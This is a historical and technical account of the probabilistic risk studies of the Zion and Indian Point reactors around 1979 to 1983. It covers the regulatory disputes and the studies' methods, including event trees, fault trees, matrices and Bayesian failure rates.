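# The utility-funded risk studies of the Zion and Indian Point nuclear reactors

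## How reactor risk was calculated before 1980

The Zion Probabilistic Safety Study of 1981 and the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study of 1982 estimated how often the reactors at two American power plants would have a severe accident, and how much harm the accidents would do. Zion's owner, Commonwealth Edison, commissioned and paid for the study of its plant north of Chicago. Indian Point's owners, Consolidated Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York, did the same for their plant on the Hudson River north of New York City. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, had singled out the two sites because so many people lived near them.

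The owners' analysts used probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the accidents a plant could have and estimates how often each would happen and what harm it would do. Government engineers had first applied the method to whole power plants in the early 1970s, and experts still disagreed about how far to trust its numbers when the owners began their studies.

### Cooling a reactor

Zion and Indian Point both had pressurized water reactors. In this design, uranium fuel heats water inside a steel vessel, and pumps drive the water around a closed loop at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The hot water runs through thin tubes in a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes, and then returns to the vessel. The steam turns the turbine.

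Control rods can stop the nuclear reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments left by splitting uranium continue to decay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full risk study of nuclear plants, put this decay heat at about 7 percent of the reactor's previous power just after shutdown. For a plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and so makes about 3,200 megawatts of heat, that is more than 200 megawatts. Decay heat drops quickly at first and then slowly. A core melt happens when cooling fails for so long that the water boils away and the fuel heats up to its melting point, about 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit.

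A core melt can begin in two ways. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or valve breaks, the pressurized water flashes to steam and escapes through the break, and emergency pumps have to replace it. In a transient, a disturbance such as a power cut requires the reactor to shut down, but either the shutdown system or the equipment that removes decay heat fails.

The containment is a strong, nearly leak-tight building around the reactor, meant to hold in steam and radioactive material. Water sprays inside it wash radioactive particles out of the air. Until the mid-1960s, regulators counted on the building to hold no matter what happened to the fuel. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, dates the end of that confidence to 1966, when experts reviewing construction permits for a reactor at Indian Point and another at Dresden, Illinois, realized that a melted core in such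 large reactors might burn through the vessel and breach the containment. Officials then had to argue that a disaster was very improbable rather than impossible, but they had no reliable way to calculate the probability.

By 1975 government analysts assumed that a melted core would always escape the reactor building eventually, usually by melting through the concrete floor into the ground, where the soil would trap most of the radioactive material. They thought it less likely that steam pressure would burst the building, which would release far more radioactive material into the air.

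### Three questions, three levels

A risk study examines what could go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. This summary comes from *Response To Specific Questions On The Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983), which the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor for Congress, wrote at a congressman's request. The simplest measure of risk multiplies likelihood by consequences. For example, about 15 million car accidents happened in the United States in 1971, and one in 300 killed someone, so the risk was about 50,000 deaths a year.

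Analysts can stop at any of three levels. A level-one study covers the plant's systems and estimates how often the core would melt. A level-two study also estimates whether and when the containment would fail and how much radioactive material would escape. A level-three study follows the material downwind and estimates how many people it would harm. Only a level-three study measures risk to the public. At every level, analysts also choose whether to include external events such as earthquakes and fires. These are hard to analyze because one earthquake can disable many safety systems at once and block evacuation roads. GAO noted that estimates for such events rely heavily on expert opinion, and that a study without them is incomplete.

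### A pipe break and two pumps

Frequencies in risk studies are rates per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. A hundred reactors operating for a year make a hundred reactor-years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that either of two emergency pumps, A and B, can then keep the core cool. Each pump fails one time in 100. An event tree starts from the break and branches at each safety system, according to whether that system works or fails. If the failures are independent, the frequency of each path is the product of the numbers along it.

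| Path after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A works | 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 | Cooled |
| Pump A fails, pump B works | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0000099 | Cooled |
| Both pumps fail | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0000001 | Melts |

On these figures the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years.

The one-in-100 figure for each pump has to come from somewhere, and complete failures of a safety system are usually too rare to count. A fault tree therefore runs backwards from the failure to its possible causes, until it reaches parts for which records exist. Where any one of several causes is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities (a close approximation when they are small). Where all of them must occur together, the analyst multiplies. Here is a fault tree for the two pumps, with one more possibility that the event tree left out,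 a power supply that both pumps share:

- No water from either pump: 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011
  - The shared power supply fails: 0.001
  - Both pumps fail for separate reasons: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
    - Pump A fails: 0.007 (motor does not start) + 0.002 (valve stuck shut) + 0.001 (left switched off after maintenance) = 0.01
    - Pump B fails: 0.01, from the same kinds of fault

With the shared supply included, the core melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years, eleven times as often as before, even though the pumps themselves are just as reliable. Analysts call the loss of several pumps through a shared supply a common-cause failure, and overlooking one is among the easiest ways to underestimate risk.

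Level two would multiply the melt frequency by the chance that the containment fails in a particular way, and level three would account for wind, rain and the number of people in the path of the release. For its 1975 study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission computed 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population.

### Means, medians, early deaths and cancers

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so analysts give each one a range and carry the ranges through the trees to get a spread of possible frequencies. The true frequency is equally likely to be above or below the median of that spread. The mean is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by probability.

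The gap between the two can be large. Reactor analysts often use a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply. It has a long tail of high values, and the tail pulls the mean above the median. If the analysts are 90 percent confident that the truth lies within a factor *F* of the median in either direction, then

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(*F*) / 1.645.

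The mean is 1.6 times the median for a factor of 5, 2.7 times for a factor of 10, and about 8.5 times for a factor of 30. An analyst who assigns more uncertainty therefore reports a higher mean, even if the median is unchanged.

Early deaths from a reactor accident follow high radiation doses and occur within about a year. Latent cancers appear over the next ten to fifty years, among a much larger number of people who received smaller doses. For an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated 170 extra cancers a year in an exposed population of 10 million, who would otherwise have 17,000 a year. This increase would be hard to detect in health statistics, but if it lasted thirty years, it would affect about 5,000 people.

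### The Reactor Safety Study

For most of the industry's early history, American regulators drew up a list of "credible" faults, such as a large pipe break, rather than calculating risk. Designers had to show that the plant could cope with each fault. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes how General Electric tried from 1953 to work out accident probabilities for the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, and conceded in 1964 that it had failed.

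The consequences of an accident were easier to estimate than its likelihood. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. A 1965 update gave far worse results because reactors had grown. To put the update in context, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, sought estimates of how likely such an accident was. According to Wellock, one contractor's estimate was as high as one major accident in 500 years of operation. Another estimate ranged from one in 100 million down to one in 10 million billion. The agency did not publish the update or the estimates of likelihood.

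In 1972 the agency tried again and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers in the American missile programme had developed fault trees ten years earlier, and Rasmussen proposed to combine them with computers and the growing records of equipment failures. Stephen Hanauer, the agency adviser who met him, was persuaded but uneasy, and asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Some 60 people worked on the study for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to 100 plants.

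The sponsoring agency was not neutral. Its general manager hoped the study would "bury" the Brookhaven report, and one commissioner, James Ramey, added a comparison of nuclear risks with everyday ones that became the executive summary. The NRC, which took over regulation in January 1975, published the final version that October as WASH-1400.

The study's central estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a chance of one in 200 each year with 100 reactors running. Wellock calls the results a revelation even to Rasmussen. In 1973 Rasmussen had given the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a melt with serious health effects, which was not far from the final study's figure of one in 3 million for ten or more early deaths. The surprise was how often the core would melt and what would cause it. Small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures mattered more than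 the giant pipe break that regulators had spent years preparing for.

Most readers saw only the executive summary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used it to compare the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from aeroplane crashes, dam failures and meteorites. It estimated that a person living near a reactor had a one in 5 billion chance each year of dying in an accident there. The summary's graphs of deaths included only those that would occur soon after an accident.

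### The Lewis review

Complaints from Congress led the NRC to appoint a review group in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. Its seven members included both critics and defenders of WASH-1400. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged event trees and fault trees sound and recommended that the NRC use them more. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had claimed to be within a factor of 5, which the group thought was too small, though it had no better number.

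One of the group's examples concerns three neighbouring control rods that all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion tries, which Rasmussen's team took as the lower bound. For the upper bound, they assumed that in one case out of 100 whatever stops one rod stops them all, which gives one in a million. Their estimate was the square root of the product of the two bounds, or one in a billion. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the group wrote. An ordinary average of the bounds is about one in 2 million, 500 times higher, and the data gave no reason to prefer either way of averaging.

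Other errors overstated the risk. WASH-1400 gave operators no credit for improvising, though improvisation had helped during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Lewis and colleagues doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as Rasmussen's team had concluded. They found the peer review inadequate and the calculations very hard to follow, and they noted that some readers had mistaken medians for means and so underestimated the predicted failure rates. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than was already established by experience, which then amounted to a few hundred reactor-years without a core melt.

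Science Applications, Inc. disagreed that the direction of the error was unknowable. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13 and that the mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12. The second figure should be treated with some caution because the firm had worked on the data and the trees for WASH-1400.

The NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings. On 18 January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary. They said they no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but they still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the method to compare designs or rank accidents, but could not make WASH-1400's probabilities the main basis for a regulatory decision.

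### After Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on a pressurized water reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped through the valve, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Human error had made a small loss of coolant much worse. WASH-1400 had ranked small losses of coolant and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this.

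The accident at Three Mile Island showed that analysts using the trees had identified the kind of accident that regulators were neglecting, though one accident could not establish whether one in 20,000 was the right frequency. Several of the groups that investigated the accident urged more use of risk studies, and analysts had completed more than a dozen by 1983. Opponents still thought the estimates, in GAO's paraphrase, "so imprecise and subject to manipulation as to be virtually useless in decisionmaking". GAO itself warned that, without a standard method, analysts could choose techniques that slanted a study towards a predetermined result.

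## The petition to close Indian Point and the regulator's response, 1979 to 1981

On 17 September 1979, less than six months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group for stricter reactor safety, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to shut down Indian Point. According to the NRC's *Request for Action Under 10 CFR 2.206*, the Union asked the agency to revoke the licence of Unit 1, the oldest of the site's three reactors, and to demand a decommissioning plan within 90 days. It also asked that Unit 2, run by Consolidated Edison, and Unit 3, run by the Power Authority, stop immediately and stay shut until a formal hearing had examined their safety.

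The Union alleged that specific defects put Units 2 and 3 in breach of NRC rules. In later comments, it stressed fire protection, ageing equipment, the instruments for monitoring an accident, and the uneven forces on a reactor when a large pipe breaks. It also objected to the site, arguing that no workable plan existed to evacuate even the nearest ten miles. It quoted the NRC's director of state programmes, Robert Ryan, who had called Indian Point an "insane" place for a reactor and "a nightmare from the point of view of emergency preparedness".

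### The people nearby

Census figures supported the Union's claim about how many people lived near Indian Point. *Report of the Task Force on Interim Operation of Indian Point* (Hanrahan and Bickwit, 1980) ranked 111 American reactor sites by the population around them in 1970.

| Distance from the reactors | Indian Point | Zion | Median of 111 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 218,398 | 190,314 | 24,269 |
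| 30 miles | 3,984,844 | 1,262,593 | 321,647 |
| 50 miles | 17,471,479 | 7,083,759 | 948,747 |

Indian Point ranked first in surrounding population at every distance. Zion ranked second at ten and fifty miles but ninth at thirty. Totals for a whole circle can mislead because the wind carries a release in one direction. Within ten miles, Zion's most crowded 22.5-degree slice had 65,000 people, about twice as many as Indian Point's. Within fifty miles, Indian Point had the more crowded slice, with 8 million people.

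### Denton's orders

The NRC handled the petition under a rule that lets anyone ask the director of its reactor office to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The director, Harold Denton, issued his decision on 11 February 1980. The NRC's *Solicitation of Comment on Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* described it as "a partial grant and a partial denial". Denton refused to stop Units 2 and 3 but ordered their owners to take extra precautions. On 29 February he issued orders to Commonwealth Edison for Zion, which the Union's petition had not covered. Denton later said he had treated the two sites the same.

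Most of the precautions concerned how people ran the plants. At Indian Point, two senior operators had to be in the control room whenever a reactor was running. The owners had 30 days to get an engineer from the reactor's manufacturer on site and to improve their training. Denton also limited the reactors' power so that the metal tubes holding the fuel would stay below 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit if a large pipe broke.

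He thought it would take one or two years to choose and install further safety equipment. He said the reactors could run in the meantime because of these precautions and because Indian Point already had features that made up for its location, such as a third pump for feeding the steam generators, spare cooling capacity in the containment, and a system that kept the building's welds under pressure to stop leaks.

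The Union disputed the features one by one. It argued that pressurizing the welds only compensated for bad welds, and that NRC rules required every plant to have equipment for cleaning the containment's air. Some of the new precautions had deadlines months away, so the Union thought it wrong to count them as protection already in place.

### Filtered vents and core catchers

Denton's precautions were meant to be temporary. For the longer term, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff wanted to know whether reactors in densely populated areas needed equipment to reduce the harm from a core melt. In a 1980 letter to someone on Staten Island, the NRC explained that such equipment might reduce a radioactive release or delay it, leaving more time for evacuation.

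The staff had two devices in mind, a filtered vent and a core catcher. A filtered vent lets steam out of the containment through filters before the pressure can burst the building. A core catcher is a heat-resistant bed under the reactor that holds molten fuel, or at least slows its path through the floor. The New York Public Interest Research Group, which wanted the plants closed, estimated that an accident would leave a day and a half to evacuate the Bronx, or four and a half days with a core catcher, and that the evacuation would take two weeks.

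In 1980 Denton required the owners only to study mitigation equipment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not decide until 1985 whether they had to install any. The owners' risk studies grew out of Denton's requirement. "I didn't really request a PRA" (probabilistic risk assessment), he told the commissioners at a meeting transcribed in *Discussion of Indian Point Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1984). He said he had told the owners of both plants to study mitigation, and they had chosen to respond with a detailed risk study.

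The choice made sense for the owners. A filtered vent is worth its cost only if it removes enough risk, and judging that requires an estimate of the existing risk. By making the estimate themselves, the owners also supplied the number the NRC would use to judge the equipment.

Denton was speaking four years after the event, but his staff had soon begun to treat the studies as part of the agency's own plans. In March 1981, *Operation of Nuclear Power Reactors in Areas of High Population Density* (Dircks 1981), by the NRC's executive director, listed the owners' risk studies among the actions under way at Indian Point, Zion and Limerick, near Philadelphia, the three sites that the staff classed as "substantially above average risk". Dircks also expected risk studies at eight more sites that the staff rated above average.

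### The task force

The commissioners neither affirmed Denton's decision nor set it aside, as a later general counsel, Plaine (1983), wrote in *Indian Point Special Proceeding*. On 30 May 1980 they announced that they would hold a hearing on the long-term safety of Units 2 and 3, and they gave a task force a few weeks to report on whether the reactors should run in the meantime. Edward Hanrahan, the director of policy evaluation, and Leonard Bickwit, then the general counsel, delivered the report in June. Risk analysts from the NRC's research office did most of the technical work.

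No full risk study of Indian Point existed yet, so the analysts estimated the effects of the site and the design separately. For the site, they started with the reactor at Surry, one of the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed for WASH-1400. They updated its results with newer computer models and dropped a smoothing technique that the Lewis group had criticized. Then they scaled the reactor up to the power of Indian Point 3 and calculated the consequences of its accidents at six sites, using the local population and wind at each. Because the reactor was always the same, any difference in the results came from the site.

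In the analysts' model, fatal doses reach only about ten miles, so New York City hardly affects the estimate of early deaths. Early injuries can occur out to about fifty miles, a range that includes the city. The estimate of latent cancers depends on the population within about 200 miles, which varies much less from site to site. Hanrahan and Bickwit therefore found that Indian Point's estimated early deaths were about 20 times those of Palisades, a Michigan site they considered typical. Its estimated early injuries were about 10 times as high, but its cancers were only twice as high. Zion's figure for early deaths was about three-quarters of Indian Point's.

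The analysts did not have time to build event trees and fault trees for the design, so they took the accidents that had dominated earlier risk studies and looked through Indian Point's systems for single weak points, such as one valve or one human error that could start an accident or make it much worse. They estimated a core melt frequency of about one in 33,000 reactor-years, falling to one in 100,000 after the changes of early 1980. The comparable figures were one in 17,000 for Surry and one in 3,300 for Crystal River in Florida, the highest of the seven other reactors on their list.

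The analysts then compared several designs at the Indian Point site. The table below shows their results for Indian Point's own design and for the Surry reactor. The figures are averages per reactor-year, and in nearly every year there would be no accident or harm.

| Reactor and site | Early deaths | Early injuries | Latent cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry reactor at Palisades | 0.00029 | 0.0012 | 0.0081 |
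| Surry reactor at Indian Point | 0.0061 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Indian Point reactor, after changes, at Indian Point | 0.00022 | 0.00027 | 0.00048 |

Replacing the Surry design with Indian Point's own reduced the estimated early deaths at the site by a factor of about 30. Hanrahan and Bickwit concluded that the site was roughly ten times riskier than a typical one and the design roughly ten times safer, so that the two "about cancel". The estimates for Indian Point were lower than those for the Surry design at the Palisades site on all three measures, but the analysts did not trust the figures enough to claim that Indian Point's risk was lower.

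The analysts were right to be cautious. The comparison of sites needed little more than census counts and weather records, which are fairly reliable. The comparison of designs relied heavily on the reviewers' judgement, and the studies behind it differed in depth. The analysts put the uncertainty in their risk curves at a factor of 10 for the more likely accidents and perhaps 100 for the rarest, which is larger than the difference they were measuring. They also admitted that too few plants had risk studies to show whether Surry was typical.

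Even if the average risk at Indian Point were the same as at other sites, a severe accident there would be less likely but would harm many more people. Hanrahan and Bickwit acknowledged that someone averse to catastrophes could reasonably demand more than a tenfold cut in probability to offset a tenfold increase in harm.

### Why the plants kept running

On 15 July 1980 the commissioners decided unanimously that the reactors could keep running during the hearing, and they explained their reasons in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* of 8 January 1981. They relied on Denton's decision and on the task force's conclusion that the overall risk at Indian Point was about the same as at a typical plant. They agreed that a successful evacuation plan would probably reduce the risk, but they did not think the lack of an approved plan set Indian Point apart, because most other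 reactor sites had none either. They left the alleged breaches of NRC rules for the hearing and relied on Denton's judgement until then.

The task force had also found that a shutdown would leave the New York City area about 250 megawatts short of its required summer reserve, and that burning oil instead would cost up to $42 million a month. The Power Authority put the cost to electricity customers at $700 million for 1980, while an opponent, Dean Corren of the Greater New York Council on Energy, estimated $2 to $4 a month for an average household. The first figure is a total for the whole system and the second is one household's share, so they are closer than they appear. The commissioners justified their decision on risk alone.

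In autumn 1980, large amounts of water leaked into the containment of Unit 2, which then shut down for months of repairs and refuelling. The commissioners let Unit 3 keep running because its containment coolers were in much better condition, and they planned to decide separately whether Unit 2 could restart.

### What the hearing should decide

The owners argued that the hearing was unfair because their plants complied with the rules and nobody had told them what further standard they had to meet. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion on Indian Point* (1980), the transcript of a meeting on 17 July, Bickwit advised the commissioners that they did not legally need a standard yet. In his view, they were conducting an investigation that resembled a trial. If they later moved to change or revoke a licence, the owners would be entitled to another hearing.

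The commissioners still had to tell the licensing board what to look for. At their next discussion, on 25 July, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcribed under the same title, Commissioner Joseph Hendrie proposed comparing Indian Point with other plants. Neither Congress nor the Commission had ever set an absolute limit on risk, and Hendrie thought it unreasonable to try to set one in this case. Commissioner Peter Bradford accepted the comparison but said that even if Indian Point turned out to be four times riskier than other sites, the commissioners would still need "some absolute concept of how much is too much".

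Bradford had no such limit to propose. He thought the hearing could start without one as long as the board only gathered evidence and made tentative findings. The board would need one first if it were to make the final decision.

By November the four commissioners were evenly split over which questions to put to the board. Bickwit (1980), in *Redraft of Indian Point Order*, set out the two positions. Bradford and Victor Gilinsky wanted the board to collect experts' estimates of the likelihood of a core melt, then assume that one had happened and the containment had failed. The board would work out where the radioactive material would go, how long an evacuation would take, and what harm would follow. Hendrie and the chairman, John Ahearne, preferred to ask about emergency plans, safety improvements and the overall risk. Their version became the basis for a compromise. In a December draft Bickwit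 removed a separate question on whether the units complied with NRC rules, though in the final order the Commission still expressed interest in resolving the Union's claims on that point.

The order of 8 January 1981 put seven questions to the board:

1. What risk do serious accidents at Units 2 and 3 pose, including accidents worse than the plants' designers had allowed for?
2. How much safer will the measures in Denton's order make the plants? (Parties could also argue here for further measures.)
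3. How well do local emergency plans meet federal guidelines, and how many hours' warning would an evacuation need?
4. What improvements in emergency planning are likely soon, and what else is feasible?
5. How do the risks compare with the range of risks from other licensed plants?
6. What would closing one or both units do to energy supplies, the environment and the economy?
7. Does the governor of New York wish to take an official position on the units' long-term operation?

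The fifth question mattered most, because the commissioners wrote that their decision would depend mainly on "how extreme" Indian Point's risks were compared with those of other plants. They cited the Lewis group's warnings about risk estimates but still considered such estimates the best available means of comparison. They argued that some of the uncertainty in absolute numbers does not affect comparisons, which is true when comparing the same reactor model at different sites but much less true when comparing different designs, where the task force had found its own comparison weakest.

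The owners had asked the commissioners to cancel the hearing because the task force had already found Indian Point no riskier overall than a typical plant. The commissioners refused. They said the task force had worked quickly and had not disclosed its detailed methods or data, and they wanted the parties to be able to test its report and offer their own evidence.

The hearing would take place near Indian Point, with witnesses and cross-examination as in a trial, but no party would carry the burden of proof. The board could only make recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would make the final decision and could seek information about Indian Point from any source. The commissioners asked for the board's recommendations within a year, but the hearings did not open until June 1982, three months after the owners had submitted the Indian Point study.

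## How the utilities' studies calculated risk

The owners of Zion and Indian Point hired the same firm, Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, to lead their risk studies. The firm worked with Fauske and Associates, a nuclear safety consultancy, and Westinghouse, which had supplied the reactors. Staff of Argonne National Laboratory reviewed both studies for the NRC's advisory committee of outside experts. In *Review of the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study*, Avery, Cho and colleagues (1982) found the two reports very similar, almost down to the format. Both studies used the same computer calculations of a melting core.

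### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

John Garrick of the lead firm and Stanley Kaplan, another consultant, explained the theory behind the method in the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the complete answer to the three questions that a risk study asks. They wrote the answer as a set of triplets,

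R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it does. The definition has lasted, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites it.

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. An accident that kills one person every ten years and an accident that kills 1,000 people every 10,000 years both average 0.1 deaths a year, but few people would regard them as the same risk. The NRC's task force had run into this problem when it compared Indian Point with other sites.

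Kaplan and Garrick's alternative was a risk curve. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their frequencies, starting from the worst. Suppose accidents that kill 10 people happen once in 10,000 reactor-years, those that kill 100 happen once in 100,000, and those that kill 1,000 happen once in a million. The curve then shows 1,000 or more deaths once in a million reactor-years, 100 or more 11 times, and 10 or more 111 times.

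The studies also distinguished between frequency and probability, though people often use one word for both. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the number of core melts in millions of years of running one plant. It has a true value even if nobody runs the trials. The studies used "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, and defined its scale using a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

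Nobody knows a plant's true core melt frequency, so the analysts assigned probabilities to its possible values. For example, they might be 50 percent confident that the core melts less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and 90 percent confident that it melts less than once in 2,000. Kaplan and Garrick called this the "probability of frequency". Applying it to a risk curve produces a family of curves, which the analysts usually drew for 10, 50 and 90 percent confidence.

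The plant's owners, the Power Authority of the State of New York and Consolidated Edison, explained these terms in everyday language in a short overview of their *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1982). They called the 50 percent figure the "best" estimate and the 90 percent figure the "upper bound", and said the true frequency was "almost certain" not to exceed the upper bound. That claim was too strong, since 90 percent confidence leaves one chance in ten that the frequency is higher. The best estimate was a median, so it was usually lower than the mean.

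Kaplan and Garrick argued that the curves are objective, even though they express belief, because two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same curves. However, the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document*, a 1984 survey of the method, states that two analysts with the same data, models and assumptions could easily differ by a factor of 3 or more on core melt frequency.

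### A chain of matrices

The analysts had too many scenarios to follow each one separately from an initial event, such as a broken pipe, to health effects, such as cancer deaths. They grouped the scenarios first into plant damage states and then into release categories. A plant damage state is a group of accidents that leave the core and the containment's cooling systems in the same condition. A release category is a group of accidents that release similar amounts of radioactive material at similar times.

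Grouping turns the calculation into a series of multiplications. Kaplan (1982), in *Matrix Theory Formalism for Event Tree Analysis*, pointed out that an event tree amounts to a matrix, or table of numbers, giving the chance of going from each "entry state" to each "exit state". The whole study then has the form

risk = **f** × **M** × **C** × **S**,

where **f** lists the frequencies of the initiating events, the plant matrix **M** gives the chance that each event leads to each plant damage state, the containment matrix **C** gives the chance that each damage state leads to each release category, and the site matrix **S** gives the chance that each release does a certain amount of harm.

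Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has only two initiating events and two damage states.

| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Chance of a melt with containment cooling | Chance of a melt without containment cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loss | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Pipe break | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Multiplying each frequency by the chances in its row, and adding up the columns, gives the frequency of each damage state:

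- Melt with containment cooling: 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000 years
- Melt without containment cooling: 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000011, or 1.1 in 100,000 years

Suppose the chance of a large release is 0.001 if the containment has cooling and 0.4 if it does not. The rate of large releases is then 0.00002 × 0.001 + 0.000011 × 0.4 = 0.0000044 a year, or 4.4 per million years. If one release in 20 blows over a town and kills at least 100 people, that happens about once in 4.5 million years.

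The analysts could also work backwards from the results to see which events contributed most to the risk. In this example, pipe breaks cause about a third of the melts but only 9 percent of the large releases. Power losses cause most of the danger because they more often leave the containment without cooling. An owner who looked only at melt frequency might spend too much on preventing pipe breaks.

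Grouping has the drawback of treating all the accidents in a group as identical from that point on. GAO called the choice of release categories subjective because no standard set existed.

### The calculation at Indian Point

The work on Indian Point began in January 1980, a few weeks before Harold Denton's formal decision on the petition, and took about two years. According to GAO, the team had more than 50 members, and its report filled about 6,000 pages in 12 volumes. The analysts developed hundreds of thousands of scenarios and sorted those in which the core melted into 21 plant damage states. They had used the same number at Zion, where a short code described each state. For example, SEFC meant a small loss of coolant and an early melt, with the containment's fan coolers and sprays both working.

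For Indian Point the analysts then drew 12 containment event trees, which branch on yes-or-no questions about what happens inside the building, such as whether there is water under the reactor vessel when it fails. The trees had more than 12,000 end points, which the analysts sorted into 13 release categories. They calculated health effects for only six of these, because early calculations suggested the others were too rare and too mild to matter. For this step they used CRACIT, a program adapted from the one Rasmussen's team had used for WASH-1400. It used local weather, population and evacuation data to calculate how each release would spread, hour by hour, and what doses people would receive.

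The containment matrix had a large effect on the results. In the main accident scenarios, the analysts gave a melt only about one chance in 10,000 of causing a serious release if the containment's cooling worked or came back in time. If an earthquake, fire or storm had disabled the sprays and fan coolers, they treated a serious release as certain. Avery and colleagues thought the analysts had probably understated the uncertainty in the matrix. When the analysts considered an outcome almost certain or almost impossible, they often gave no range for its probability.

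The site matrix also contained a judgement called the "source term multiplier", which allowed for the chance that less radioactive material would escape than the analysts' basic calculations assumed. Avery and colleagues found that the multiplier reduced the effective release and the resulting harm by more than a factor of ten in the Zion study, and by a similar amount in the Indian Point study. They considered the multiplier inadequately justified.

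The analysts also modelled the Indian Point plants as they would be after nine improvements, some of which resulted from the study itself. At Unit 2, for example, the owner was rewiring the pumps that supply fuel to the emergency diesel generators, so that each generator would power its own main fuel pump. The owners were still making such changes when they submitted the study, so the results described somewhat safer plants than those in operation.

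### Failure rates from few failures

The plant matrix depends on fault trees, which need a failure rate for every pump, valve and circuit breaker. A single plant rarely has enough failures on record to supply them. The analysts therefore used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E).

Here φ is the unknown failure rate and E is the evidence. The prior, p(φ), is the probability the analyst gives each possible rate before seeing the evidence. The likelihood, p(E | φ), is the chance of seeing that evidence if the rate were φ. The result, p(φ | E), is the posterior, and dividing by p(E) makes its probabilities add up to 1.

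The arithmetic is easiest when the prior is a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with two parameters, the shape and the rate. The shape acts like a number of failures and the rate like a number of trials, and the mean is the shape divided by the rate. A prior with shape 0.5 and rate 500, equivalent to half a failure in 500 trials, has a mean of 0.001. If the pump then fails twice in 1,000 trials, the analyst adds 2 to the shape and 1,000 to the rate. The new mean is 2.5 / 1,500, or about 0.0017, which lies between the prior mean and the 0.002 observed for the pump.

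The same two failures would hardly have changed the mean of a narrower prior. With shape 50 and rate 50,000, the mean also starts at 0.001 but rises only to 0.00102. The choice of prior therefore matters most where there is little evidence.

Sandia National Laboratories examined how this worked in practice when it reviewed the Zion study for the NRC. Berry, Brisbin and colleagues, in *Review and Evaluation of the Zion Probabilistic Safety Study*, reproduced the analysts' data, including these examples:

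| Failure at Zion, per attempt | General industry estimate | Zion's own record | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator does not start | 0.03 | 30 in 1,693 | 0.018 |
| Motor-operated valve does not work | 0.004 | 14 in 11,310 | 0.0016 |
| Steam-driven feedwater pump does not start | 0.004 | 6 in 231 | 0.023 |

In these cases the plant's own record largely determined the result, even for the feedwater pump, which had performed much worse than the industry estimate. The prior mattered more for the safety injection pumps, which replace lost cooling water. They had run for only 46 hours, without failing, and Berry and colleagues calculated that the prior had about ten times the weight of that record.

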